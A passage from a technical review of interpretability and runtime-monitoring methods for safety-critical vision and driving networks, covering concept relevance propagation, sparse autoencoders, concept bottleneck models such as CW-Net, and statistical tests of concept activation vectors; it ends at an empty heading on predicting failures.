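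More importantly, the test asks whether the corners are in the picture, and an operator needs to know whether the estimate is wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, define model scope by the second question: an image is out of scope if the network gets it wrong. They tested three monitors on a runway detector, a small version of YOLO, with 2,212 images from the original LARD data set. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of them. The percentages in the third and fourth columns refer to all images:

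| Monitor | What it checks | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | aircraft position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Out of distribution | brightness, saturation, entropy, edges | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Out of model scope | values in the last layer before the output | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

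Random alarms would be right 20% of the time, so the first two monitors were hardly better than chance on these images. The third, which flags values outside the ranges it recorded for correct detections, was clearly better but caught only a fifth of the errors.

The internal monitor did much worse on damaged images. Under the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the internal monitor caught about one in 17 of these errors. The out-of-distribution monitor caught all of them, but only because it rejected every image. Like the body-part check for pedestrian detectors, the internal monitor can fail along with the network it checks. Valentin's monitor could fail the same way if noise activated some of its 34 atoms, but the study included no damaged images, so it didn't test this.

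### Objects recognised by their surroundings

A dictionary describes the embedding, but an engineer investigating one detection wants to know which concepts contributed to that box and where they were in the image. Concept relevance propagation, the method with which Achtibat and colleagues explained age estimates and bird species, answers both questions. It starts with an output score and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. If unit $i$ has the activation $a_i$ and feeds the output with the weight $w_i$, its relevance is

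$$R_i = \frac{a_i w_i}{\sum_j a_j w_j} \, R_{out}$$

The analyst keeps the relevance of one unit at a chosen layer, sets the rest to zero and propagates the remaining relevance back to the pixels. The resulting map shows which parts of the image contributed to that unit's activation.

In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to detectors such as YOLOv6 and segmentation networks such as DeepLabV3+. They did so because ordinary attribution maps for these networks mostly resemble the predicted box or mask, and so tell the user little new. In their version, L-CRP, the analyst starts from the object in question instead of a label for the whole image.

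Suppose a detector gives a bicycle a score of 8, and two units feed this score. One responds to wheels and, with an activation of 2 and a weight of 1, contributes 2. The other responds to a rider's legs and torso and, with an activation of 3 and a weight of 2, contributes 6. Three quarters of the relevance therefore goes through the rider unit. Its map marks the person on the saddle, mostly above the bicycle, while a combined map would blend the rider and the wheels into one patch around the box. Such a detector would recognise bicycles largely by their riders, and could miss a riderless one lying in the road after a crash.

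Removing the rider would not necessarily lower the score by 75%, because other units might respond differently to the changed image. An engineer could measure the actual change by erasing the rider from the picture and running the detector again, as Shetty and colleagues did with cars.

*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) reports such a context cue in a real driving model, GTRS. The model rates possible paths on several criteria, including whether they obey traffic lights. A unit that responds to a car close ahead influenced the traffic-light rating. Cars often queue at red lights, so the correlation makes sense, but it will not help when the car in front drives through a red light.

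### Sparse autoencoders in driving models

GTRS is an end-to-end model, meaning it plans a path from camera images without a separate pedestrian detector. Both 2026 driving studies described here train sparse autoencoders on such models. The models' embeddings mix what the camera shows with the car's speed and route instruction, which makes the discovered concepts harder to interpret.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) studied a planner with a single front camera. Grouping atoms that tend to be active together produced four clusters, which corresponded to left turns, right turns, slow driving straight ahead and fast driving straight ahead. The most active cluster indicated the intended direction in 98.3% of scenes, but the planner receives the direction as an input, so the atoms only had to preserve it. When the researchers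 combined the same images with different directions and driving histories, these two inputs alone accounted for 67% of the variation in the atoms. The image accounted for 14.3% by itself and another 18.5% in combination with them.

Gagvani and colleagues also edited images, such as by turning a green light red or adding a stop sign or a pedestrian, and recorded which atoms changed. Then they increased the same atoms directly and measured whether the planner braked. The direction of the two effects agreed in 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation was 0.172, so an atom's response to the edit explained only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. They describe the alignment as consistently positive, but an engineer who finds an atom that responds to red lights can't assume that it makes the car stop.

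In GTRS, Motzkus and Bernhard switched off three units and improved the model's overall driving score from 0.496 to 0.593. The score for keeping to the drivable area improved most, while the score for progress along the route fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so the car drove more cautiously. They chose one unit because it lowered several ratings, and the other two because they were influential and closely correlated with the first. They did not name any of the three units, so the improvement does not explain what had been wrong with the driving.

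The autoencoder they chose explained 99.5% of the variation in the embeddings, but simply inserting it into the model lowered the driving score from 0.524 to 0.497. A larger one explained slightly less, 99.2%, but raised the score to 0.552. The small part that a dictionary leaves out can therefore affect the output. Valentin's dictionary leaves out up to a tenth, and the study does not report how accurately the head locates corners from the reconstructed embeddings.

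### Naming the discovered directions

Researchers usually name an atom by looking at the images that activate it most strongly, but these can be very unrepresentative. In the landing study, an atom active in 1% of patches is active in about 120,000 of them, and the researchers looked at four per atom. All four may show threshold stripes while the rest include car parks and greenhouse roofs.

Heatmaps add evidence about location but can mislead. Motzkus and Bernhard point out that a unit may encode lighting or weather, which has no specific location in the image, or respond to everything except a certain object. It may also depend on the car's speed, which the camera image does not contain. In GTRS, the structure of the image encoder also produces high relevance in the middle of the image, whatever the unit represents.

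A language or vision-language model can name thousands of atoms quickly, and software can score the names. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* describes one scoring method for language models. A judge model drafts a description from examples, then predicts which new texts will activate the feature, and the score is the share of correct predictions. The same method could work for images, but the test set would need enough images that activate the atom. Otherwise, a judge that always answered "inactive" would score well.

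Automatic naming can also bring back the problem that dictionary learning was meant to solve. An engineer could map an atom into CLIP's space and look up the nearest caption, but the search always returns a caption from the list, so an unexpected cue is likely to get the name of the nearest expected one. Gagvani and colleagues named their clusters after the most common route instruction and the average speed in the 50 strongest scenes. If the "slow, straight ahead" cluster responded to queues at traffic lights, the route instruction and speed would not show this.

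*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the discovered features as hypotheses to test in controlled experiments. An engineer could test an atom named "threshold stripes" by writing down how it should respond, then painting out the stripes on some runways and adding similar stripes to a car park. The names, like neuron rules, need checking after every retraining. Valentin and colleagues trained five versions of their network and found similar shares of content in all of them, but have not yet examined whether the same atoms reappear.

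## Networks built to reason through named concepts

An engineer who finds a concept in a trained network still has to show that the output depends on it. Some researchers instead design networks whose output must depend on named concepts. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of these concepts from the image, then computes its output from those predictions alone. In March 2026, MIT News gave the example of a bird classifier that identifies "yellow legs" and "blue wings" before it predicts a barn swallow.

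### Training and correcting a concept bottleneck

The model has two parts. A concept predictor $g$ turns the image $x$ into concept scores $\hat c$, and a head $h$ turns these scores into the output $\hat y = h(\hat c)$. Training usually minimises a loss that also has two parts:

$$L = L_{task}(\hat y, y) + \lambda \sum_j L_{concept}(\hat c_j, c_j)$$

The first part penalises wrong outputs, the second penalises wrong concept scores, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Every training image therefore needs a label for each concept as well as one for the output.

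Suppose such a model has to decide whether a candidate box contains a pedestrian, using only "head", "torso" and "legs". It computes 2 · head + 2 · torso + 3 · legs − 4.5 and turns the sum into a probability with a sigmoid. A man in dark trousers is standing on a wet road:

| | Head | Torso | Legs | Sum | Probability of "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own scores | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.31 |
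| After an engineer sets "legs" to 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| A wheelchair user with a blanket over the legs, all scores correct | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

The model misses the man. If each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, the output loss is 1.17 and the concept losses add up to 2.63, of which 2.30 comes from "legs". Weighting the concept losses by $\lambda$ = 0.5 gives a total loss of 2.49.

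An engineer who sees the legs in the picture can correct that one score. The output then changes to "pedestrian", which shows that the fault was in the concept predictor. For the wheelchair user, every score is right but the output is still wrong, so the fault is in the head or in the list of concepts. Hu and colleagues needed CLIP as a reference to separate these two kinds of error in an ordinary network, and their method sometimes attributed an error to the wrong part. In a bottleneck, a person who can see the picture can separate them without such a reference, although nobody can make these corrections while the car is moving.

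### Leakage

Training doesn't guarantee that the score for "legs" describes only legs, as the example assumed, because a score between 0 and 1 can carry extra information in its decimals. Researchers call this leakage. De Santis explains in MIT News that training rewards performance, so a model may use concepts nobody knows about.

Suppose a head computes 20 · legs − 3, and most people with covered legs in the training images are on zebra crossings. For one of these people, a concept predictor that responds only to legs might output 0.05, which makes the sum −2 and the probability of "pedestrian" 0.12. A second predictor that adds 0.2 whenever there are stripes would output 0.25, which raises the sum to 2 and the probability to 0.88. For this image, the second predictor's task loss is lower by 2.0, while its concept loss is higher by only 0.24, or 0.12 after multiplying by $\lambda$. Training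 will favour the second predictor unless the training images also include many empty crossings.

An assessor who counts every score below 0.5 as "absent" would judge the concept correct in both cases, even though the output now depends on the stripes, the same spurious cue that caused Network B to err.

Engineers can test for leakage by rounding every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the head. If accuracy drops sharply, the head was relying on the decimals. Some of that reliance may be legitimate, since a score of 0.6 can also mean that a leg is half hidden. Engineers can also train the concept predictor on the concept labels alone and the head afterwards, so that training doesn't push the predictor to encode extra information about the output. Separate training doesn't help if legs and stripes appear together in the labelled images, because the predictor may then learn stripes as part of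 "legs", just as a concept vector can.

### Body parts in the internal space of a pedestrian detector

Feifel (2025), in *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, builds body parts into a detector in a looser way. The encoder produces an embedding for each position on a grid, and the detector learns four concept vectors along with its other weights, for head, torso, arm and leg. These vectors are points, and what counts is the squared distance from an embedding $z$ to the vector $c_l$ of body part $l$:

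$$\Delta_l = \sum_k (z_k - c_{l,k})^2$$

If the vector for "leg" is (1.2, 1.9), an embedding of (1, 2) has a distance of 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, and an embedding of (2, 1) has a distance of 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. The detector labels a position "leg" if the distance is below a threshold, which it also learns.

Two extra loss terms organise the embedding space. One pulls the embeddings of leg pixels towards the "leg" vector. The other pushes the embeddings of background and other body parts away from it, up to a margin of three times the critical distance, and pushes hardest on those closest to the boundary.

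A parallel branch predicts each pedestrian's centre and size from the same encoder, without using the body parts, and a simple rule then rejects boxes that contain no body part. The detector could therefore find a centre from the zebra crossing and still pass the rule because the box happens to contain a leg. An earlier design in the thesis calculates the centre from distances to four learned vectors, which guarantees that the vectors are used. But training chose them without labels, and when Feifel inspected the pedestrians closest to each one, it was hard to tell what distinguished them.

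To measure accuracy, Feifel concentrates on clearly visible pedestrians within 24 metres, taken as the stopping distance from 30 km/h, and between 24 and 48 metres, for 50 km/h. The main score is the percentage of these pedestrians that the detector misses, averaged over nine confidence thresholds. The thresholds depend on how many "ghosts" the user tolerates, meaning false boxes unrelated to any person. The comparison is with a detector that predicts the same body parts and boxes without the organised space. On SynPeDS, a set of synthetic street scenes, the results with two different encoders were:

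| Encoder and distance | Ordinary detector | With concept vectors |
|---|---|---|
| MDLA, within 24 m | 2.71% | 2.44% |
| MDLA, 24 to 48 m | 1.95% | 1.69% |
| HRNet, within 24 m | 3.24% | 3.38% |
| HRNet, 24 to 48 m | 1.79% | 1.92% |

Feifel describes the concept-based detector as better on all metrics, which is true only with the MDLA encoder. Even there, the result depends on the threshold. With 0.1 ghosts per image, it missed 2.06% of the nearer pedestrians, compared with 2.26% for the ordinary detector. With one false box of any kind per image, it missed 1.92%, compared with 1.73%, and at the longer distance it did worse at both settings. The safest reading is that organising the space left accuracy about the same. (A tenth of a ghost per image is also a lot for a car. At ten images a second, it means one ghost every second, unless later software filters them out.)

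The thesis adds "assurance metrics", which measure the internal space itself. Cluster quality compares the typical distance $a$ from a body part's embeddings to their vector with the distance $b$ from background embeddings to the same vector:

$$CQ = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation. Using median distances, the concept-based detector reached 0.85 and the ordinary one 0.52. A stricter version compares nearly the largest $a$ with nearly the smallest $b$, for which the thesis reports 0.91 and −0.19, respectively. By this definition, the strict value can never exceed the median one, so 0.91 and 0.85 cannot both be right, and the median figures seem safer to use.

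Feifel argues that this is better evidence than measuring an ordinary network, because the designer states in advance how the space should be organised and then checks that it is. The argument is fair for the training method but weaker for safety, since cluster quality rose from 0.52 to 0.85 while the miss rate hardly changed. A significance test in the thesis adds little, because it compares background positions with positions that the network had labelled as body parts based on their closeness to the vectors.

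The stronger evidence comes from Feifel's test of both detectors on Cityscapes, a collection of photographs from real cities, after training them only on synthetic images. A further version, ConDA, was also trained on unlabeled real images, using the concept-based detector's predictions as provisional labels.

| Training | Missed within 24 m | Missed at 24 to 48 m | Overlap of body-part masks (IoU) |
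|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, synthetic images | 11.74% | 19.73% | 0.48 |
| With concept vectors, synthetic images | 9.98% | 17.53% | 0.60 |
| ConDA, plus unlabelled real images | 3.09% | 9.27% | 0.67 |
| Ordinary, labelled real images | 0.24% | 3.58% | 0.75 |

The concept vectors clearly improved the body-part masks on unfamiliar images and somewhat reduced the number of missed pedestrians. This could lower labelling costs, because a simulator can supply body-part masks automatically, whereas people have to draw them on photographs. But ConDA still missed about 13 times as many nearby pedestrians as the detector trained on labelled real images, so synthetic labels can't yet replace real ones.

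### A plausibility check beside the detector

A manufacturer may not want to replace a detector that already works. *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception* (Keser, 2023) sets out a doctoral research plan for a separate checker that would run beside the detector and compare each output with what people know about the world. The checker should give a reason with its verdict, in the form "it is a car, because …". Keser considers concept bottlenecks promising for this and cites a 2023 study, written with Schwalbe and others, that used them to verify object detectors' output.

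For example, a detector might report a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.9 where there is only a poster column. If the checker scores "head" at 0.1, "torso" at 0.2 and "legs" at 0.1, it can mark the detection as implausible and show these low scores as the reason.

The checker runs only when the detector outputs a detection, so it can catch false boxes but not missed people. Keser therefore plans a second stage that builds the check into the detector, and a third that uses views from several vehicles. The body-part check by Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid searches the whole image and can find missed pedestrians, but it fails when the detector's encoder does. A separate checker has its own encoder, so it is less likely to fail on the same inputs as the detector.

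Because of that independence, the concept scores explain why the checker accepted a box but may not explain why the detector produced it. Rejecting boxes also risks missing pedestrians. If a detector finds 970 of 1,000 pedestrians and the checker wrongly rejects 2% of them, the number of missed people rises from 30 to about 49. Lowering the confidence in a doubtful box, or having the car slow down, would be safer than deleting the box. Keser also warns that bottlenecks depend on good interpretable features and may lose important details by simplifying.

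### From perception to driving control

Concept bottlenecks can also produce driving commands. An early example, *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (2023), used concept scores as the visual input for predicting steering and the distance to the vehicle in front. It performed about as well as models that used ordinary visual features. One aim was to tell whether a driver changed the following distance because of something on the road or because of a change in preference. Concepts such as a queue ahead can help to explain this behaviour even if they don't explain how the network recognised the queue.

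CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network) applied the idea in a real car. Researchers from MIT and the self-driving company Motional published it in *Nature* on 2 September 2026. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, they insert a concept classifier into the middle of an existing planner, the network that decides where the car should go next. The classifier turns the planner's internal representation into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". These scores go to the planner's final stage, which rates possible paths, and to a display for the person in the car.

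The training data contained 130 million driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. CW-Net learned these concepts and also learned to imitate the original planner's decisions, so that the car would drive as before. In Motional's own account, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) reports a difference of less than 1% in driving capability between CW-Net and leading planners.

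This is a good result, though an average can hide rare situations in which the two planners would act differently. It also makes testing for leakage more important, because imitating a planner's choice of path requires a lot of detail, and training that rewards the imitation can push some of that detail into the concept scores. Tomov calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the final stage uses only the concepts. This design ensures that the scores affect the choice of path, but a score may still carry information beyond what its name suggests.

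### The cone and the cyclist

On a private test track, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the person behind the wheel assumed the cone was the cause. When the researchers removed it, the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. Tomov concludes that the planner was "hallucinating" one based on its training data. In a concept bottleneck, engineers can test this explanation directly by setting the stopped-vehicle score to zero and checking whether the planner still stops the car.

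In the second case, the car consistently stopped for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner had accounted for the cyclist. But the score for "close to cyclist" was low, and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen paths that would have led to a collision. A backup braking system had stopped the car each time.

According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, which describes the published paper, the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to receive information about cyclists. Tomov also says the car was detecting the cyclist properly. MIT News is less precise, attributing the problem to a model that "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist", which sounds like a fault in perception.

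The case shows that CW-Net reveals little about perception, because it explains the planner. A low cyclist score could mean that the cameras missed the cyclist, that the planner never received the detection, or that the concept classifier was wrong. To find out which, an engineer has to compare the score with the perception system's own list of objects. In this car, the list contained the cyclist, so retraining the pedestrian and cyclist detector would have wasted time. Explaining a failure within perception would require a bottleneck or one of the other methods inside the perception network.

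The case also contradicts Tomov's claim that if the car brakes, a concept must have triggered it. Here the backup system, which lies outside the planner, braked the car without any concept triggering it. A display of concepts covers only the component it belongs to. The low score was informative only because the driver could see the cyclist. If the cyclist had been hidden from the driver, the score would have looked the same as on an empty road.

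### Whether the explanations helped people

The track cases involved people who were watching closely and can't show how often such a display helps, so the researchers ran online studies with recordings from Las Vegas. According to The Rundown, one involved nine experts from Motional and 30 people without expertise. Another, with 99 participants after attention checks, compared the concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The researchers report that concepts improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour, including during surprising events in the larger study.

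Giving the comparison group speed and steering was sensible, since any extra information might help people pay attention. Alqaraawi and colleagues had found that saliency maps helped people very little in predicting a classifier's output, so a gain from concepts is encouraging. But there were only nine experts, so each accounts for 11 percentage points of any result for that group. In the recordings for the larger study, a person was driving the car, so if participants had to predict its movements, they were predicting a human driver's behavior rather than the planner's mistakes.

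Predicting a stop from a recording is also easier than supervising a moving car. The Rundown, citing the project's web page, reports that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a display in a production car would have to avoid distracting them. At 50 km/h, a driver who reads for two seconds travels 28 metres. The studies didn't test whether the explanations prevent crashes. For now, the display seems most useful to engineers and to safety drivers on supervised tests, who can look at it and investigate later.

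### Choosing between a built-in and a later explanation

The designs differ most in what they can guarantee about the use of concepts:

| Design | Concept labels | Effect on accuracy | Does the output have to use the concepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict bottleneck | for every training image | may fall if the list omits something relevant | yes |
| Feifel's detector | body-part masks for the training images | about the same | only through the rule that rejects boxes without body parts |
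| Separate checker | for the checker's training images | detector unchanged, but correct boxes may be rejected | no |
| CW-Net | 130 million labelled scenes | difference in driving below 1% | yes, in the planner |
| Concept vector in a finished network | examples for each concept studied | none | no, so engineers have to test it |

Software probably produced most of the labels for CW-Net's 130 million scenes, since labelling them by hand at ten seconds each would take one person about 180 working years. Software can work out "close to cyclist" from recorded positions, but not "legs" or "worn runway paint", so this method suits planning models better than perception models. For perception, developers usually have to choose between paying people to label images and accepting the weaknesses of synthetic images.

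Changing the list of concepts later also takes a lot of work. When Fremont and colleagues found that a crossing runway confused TaxiNet, an engineer could have collected examples and fitted a new concept vector without changing the network. Adding a concept to a bottleneck requires labelling the training data for it, retraining the network and repeating the safety tests. A bottleneck therefore suits concepts that are known in advance and unlikely to change, such as the parts of a runway. A concept that should not affect the output, such as the aircraft's shadow, does not belong in a bottleneck, because including it would let the head use it directly. Engineers still have to look for such cues with the methods for finished networks.

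In return, an assessor can see which scores the head received and, if the head is linear, how much each contributed. For the man in dark trousers, "head" contributed 1.8, "torso" 1.6 and "legs" 0.3. This makes the reasoning easier to document, and researchers have built a safety case on a concept bottleneck. But the encoder that produces the scores is as opaque as before. The score of 0.1 for "legs" explains why the model missed the man, though the assessor cannot tell whether dark trousers, the wet road or something else caused that score.

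## Testing whether an explanation is true of the network

A concept vector can represent something other than the concept it is named after. An assessor who reads that a detector relies on legs therefore needs evidence for each step behind that claim. The order of the tests matters, because removing "legs" from the network proves little if its vector also represents zebra crossings.

| Test | What it measures | What a failure looks like | Question it helps to answer |
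|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | whether the vector follows the named concept | accuracy drops when the concept appears in unusual surroundings | Is the concept represented? |
| Repeatability | how much the result depends on the example images | a concept matters in one run and not in the next | Is it represented, and does the output depend on it? |
| Use | whether the output changes when someone adds or removes the concept | no change, or an equal change after an unrelated edit | Does the output depend on it? |
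| Prediction | whether the explanation identifies new images that will fail | failures are equally common with and without the claimed cause | When will the system fail? |

### Checking that the vector follows the concept

Engineers usually judge a concept vector by how accurately its classifier sorts images with and without the concept. Accuracy on the training images is not a useful measure. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) trained classifiers for 148 kinds of object in ResNet50, a network trained on ImageNet, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. Every classifier sorted its training images perfectly, because the layer produced far more numbers per image than there were training images.

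The first classifiers averaged 81% accuracy on new images. To test whether this accuracy came from the objects, the researchers trained a second set of classifiers on images without the objects. For "horse", they collected 50 images without horses that the first classifier had wrongly classified as horses. They labelled these "horse" and trained a new classifier to separate them from other images without horses. Classifiers trained this way recognised the real objects with 74% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors for an object was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room.

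Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary concept vectors rely heavily on spurious correlations, but their experiment doesn't establish how heavily. The mistaken images may include cows as well as empty pastures, and a cow shares visible features with a horse. The second classifier also learns from the first one's mistakes, which guarantees some similarity between the two. Still, the result shows that held-out accuracy doesn't prove that a vector follows its concept.

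A better test separates the concept from its usual surroundings. The researchers cut the objects out of the test images and put them on random backgrounds. They also calculated how much each position in the image contributed to the concept score, and measured localisation as the share of the positive contributions that fell on the object. In the earlier four-position "leg" example, the weighted sums were −2, 1, 4 and −1. The positive sums total 5, and 4 of that came from a position labelled "leg", so the share is 80%.

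| How the vector was learned | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, random backgrounds | Positive contributions on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, separate weights for each position | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Classifier, same weights at every position | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Difference of means, same weights at every position | 82.3% | 53.9% | 15.5% |
| Trained on object masks, same weights at every position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

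The vectors trained on masks had the highest accuracy on random backgrounds but the lowest on ordinary images, so an engineer who chose vectors by their accuracy on ordinary images would have rejected them.

Some of the drop may occur because the pasted cut-outs look unnatural. If pasting lowers every concept score, many images will fall below the old threshold even if those with the object still score higher than those without. Reporting how often an image with the concept outscores one without it would avoid this problem. The localisation figures also need a baseline, because a vector that responds equally everywhere will have 16% of its contributions on the objects if they fill 16% of the picture.

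Maps of the contributions can reveal problems that don't show up in accuracy scores. The classifier's vector for "building" often responded to an upper corner of the image. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that the corner helped show whether the picture was taken outdoors.

For a pedestrian detector, real photographs would be more convincing than cut-outs. An engineer testing the vector for "legs" could collect photographs of people on crossings, people on plain roads, empty crossings and empty roads, and report the accuracy for each group. If the vector partly encodes the crossing's stripes, accuracy would be lowest on empty crossings and on people away from crossings.

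### Repeating the measurement with other images

Engineers often randomly select the images that lack the concept, so a second run can give a different vector. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) warns that a TCAV score might be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. An engineer would conclude from the first run that the concept tends to raise the output, and from the second that it has no consistent effect.

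Under some technical assumptions, the variance of a concept vector provably falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random images. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so using four times as many random images halves it. If one entry of the vector has a standard deviation of 0.08 with 50 random images, an engineer can expect about 0.04 with 200 and 0.02 with 800. Experiments with 10 to 300 random examples confirmed the rate for image classifiers, language models, vision-language models and a small network that predicts income from tables.

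This analysis keeps the concept images fixed, although another engineer might have collected different ones. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, give the variability of a difference of means when both groups are random samples:

$$\text{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_{without}}{n_{without}} + \frac{\Sigma_{with}}{n_{with}}$$

Each $\Sigma$ describes how much the embeddings vary within a group, and each $n$ is the number of images in that group. Suppose an entry has a variance of 1 in both groups, with 50 images in each. The vector's variance in that entry is 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04, and its standard deviation is 0.20. Increasing the number of images without the concept to 200 reduces the standard deviation only to 0.16, and even an unlimited number would leave it at 0.14. For a concept such as "wheelchair user at dusk", the shortage of concept images will limit the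 precision. Repeated runs should therefore redraw both groups.

The choice of images without the concept can matter more than their number. If the comparison images for "legs" show kitchens and beaches instead of streets, adding more of them only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong vector. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work in which vectors for the same concept, learned from different image collections, had low cosine similarity. In a worst-case demonstration, Schnoor and colleagues deliberately manipulated the vector for a ResNet-18 classifier of small photographs, shifting the sensitivities of chosen classes towards positive or negative values. Although this manipulation was deliberate, it gives assessors a good reason to ask how the developers chose the comparison images, and to repeat the analysis with another reasonable choice.

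A repeatable vector can still be wrong. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means because it gives the most stable vectors for a given amount of computing, but in the table above it did worst on random backgrounds. More training images didn't help, because the mean barely changes if, for example, one horse in 100 stands on a beach and the rest on grass. A classifier can adjust its boundary to include that horse.

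### Stabilising the TCAV score

The TCAV score can remain unstable even when the vector is precise. The score counts only the sign of each image's sensitivity, so a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign for an image whose sensitivity is near zero. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the score often stopped falling as they added random images. They recommend splitting these images into several groups, computing a score from each and averaging the results. With $s$ independent runs, the variance of the average falls as $1/s$.

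Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute this advice. Each smaller group produces a noisier vector, which also pulls the average score towards 0.5. They use all the images to learn a single vector and replace the yes-or-no votes with gradual ones:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\left(\kappa\,\frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of images, $S(x_i)$ is the sensitivity for image $x_i$, and $\tau_i$ is its standard deviation across the vectors that other samples could have produced. The function $\Phi$, the cumulative bell curve, rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The constant $\kappa$ sets how sharply it rises. With $\kappa$ = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 for every image, four images could give:

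| Image | Sensitivity | TCAV vote | α-TCAV vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.02 | 1 | 0.54 |
| C | −0.02 | 0 | 0.46 |
| D | −0.40 | 0 | 0.02 |
| *score* | | 0.50 | 0.51 |

If another sample changes image B's sensitivity to −0.02, the TCAV score drops to 0.25, while the α-TCAV score falls only to 0.49.

With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the new score has the same expected value as an average over $s$ runs. If the noise follows a bell curve, the score's variance is never larger than the average's and is typically about a third smaller. With $\kappa = 1$, each vote estimates the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, but this version varies more than the average over several runs. Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds. For safety evidence, the choice between the two methods should rarely matter. If a concept seems important under one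 and neutral under the other, the evidence is too weak to support a claim.

α-TCAV doesn't measure how strongly a concept affects the output. With enough images, $\tau_i$ becomes so small that a sensitivity of 0.001 also receives a vote close to 1. Nor can it correct a vector that follows the wrong concept.

None of these experiments used an object detector. Tests on a detector should compare results for the same candidate box across repeated runs. They should also count the fits that fail, as some of Mikriukov and colleagues' fits did in YOLOv5, because reporting only the successful ones would make the method look more stable than it is.

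### Removing and adding the concept

A sensitivity describes a very small step, so the next test changes the concept by a realistic amount. Engineers can do this in the image, by painting out a crossing, or in the activations. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a method that replaces an activation's component along the concept vector with its average value in images without the concept. For an activation $a$, a concept vector $v$ of length 1 and the average activation $\bar a$ of images without the concept, the edited activation is

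$$a' = a - (v \cdot a)\,v + (v \cdot \bar a)\,v$$

If $v$ = (0.6, 0.8), $a$ = (6, 3) and $\bar a$ = (1, 3), the component of $a$ along $v$ is 6 and the average component is 3. The edit therefore subtracts $3v$ from $a$, giving (4.2, 0.6). If the head's pedestrian score is half the sum of the two numbers, it falls from 4.5 to 2.4. An explanation based on the concept has to predict this change.

Setting the component to zero instead would give (2.4, −1.8). The head might then receive a value that no image can produce, as with Canizales and colleagues' erasures. Using the average makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it, because the network may never produce 4.2 and 0.6 together. If most crossings in the training data have people on them, the activations for "crossing" and "person" may also overlap, so removing one partly removes the other. The pedestrian score would then fall even if the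 head ignored crossings.

Edits to the image avoid impossible activations, but they can leave blurred edges or unnatural textures that affect the output. Delzer and Bender also describe counterfactual explanations, in which software searches for a small, meaningful change that flips the network's answer. In one example, a classifier of smiling faces had learned to rely on a watermark. To turn "not smiling" into "smiling", the software made the watermark bolder and left the mouth unchanged. The search must stay close to real photographs, or it may find an adversarial pattern that flips the answer without revealing any concept.

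Every edit needs a control. For a painted-out crossing, the engineer can repaint an equally large area of plain asphalt. For activations, the usual control is a step of the same length in a random direction, but this is a weak control. In a layer with 512 numbers, the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically only about 0.04, so a random step will hardly move the output in any particular way. Vectors learned from random groups of images, or from real concepts that should not matter, are stronger controls. If the claimed concept has a larger effect than 99 comparable controls, chance alone would produce this result only 1% of the time. An engineer who tries 100 irrelevant concepts should expect one of them to pass this test, so the report should list every concept tested.

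The assessor can also use cases with a known answer, as Hu and colleagues did when they deliberately damaged parts of a network. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed TCAV scores for "dog" across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A step towards "dog" raised the output for dog breeds in about 70% of cases, compared with roughly 50% for most other classes. Several late layers, however, showed no clear rise for dogs. The researchers attribute this to the concept vectors rather than to missing information in those layers, so a negative result from one layer doesn't prove that the network ignores a concept.

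### Predicting failures on new images

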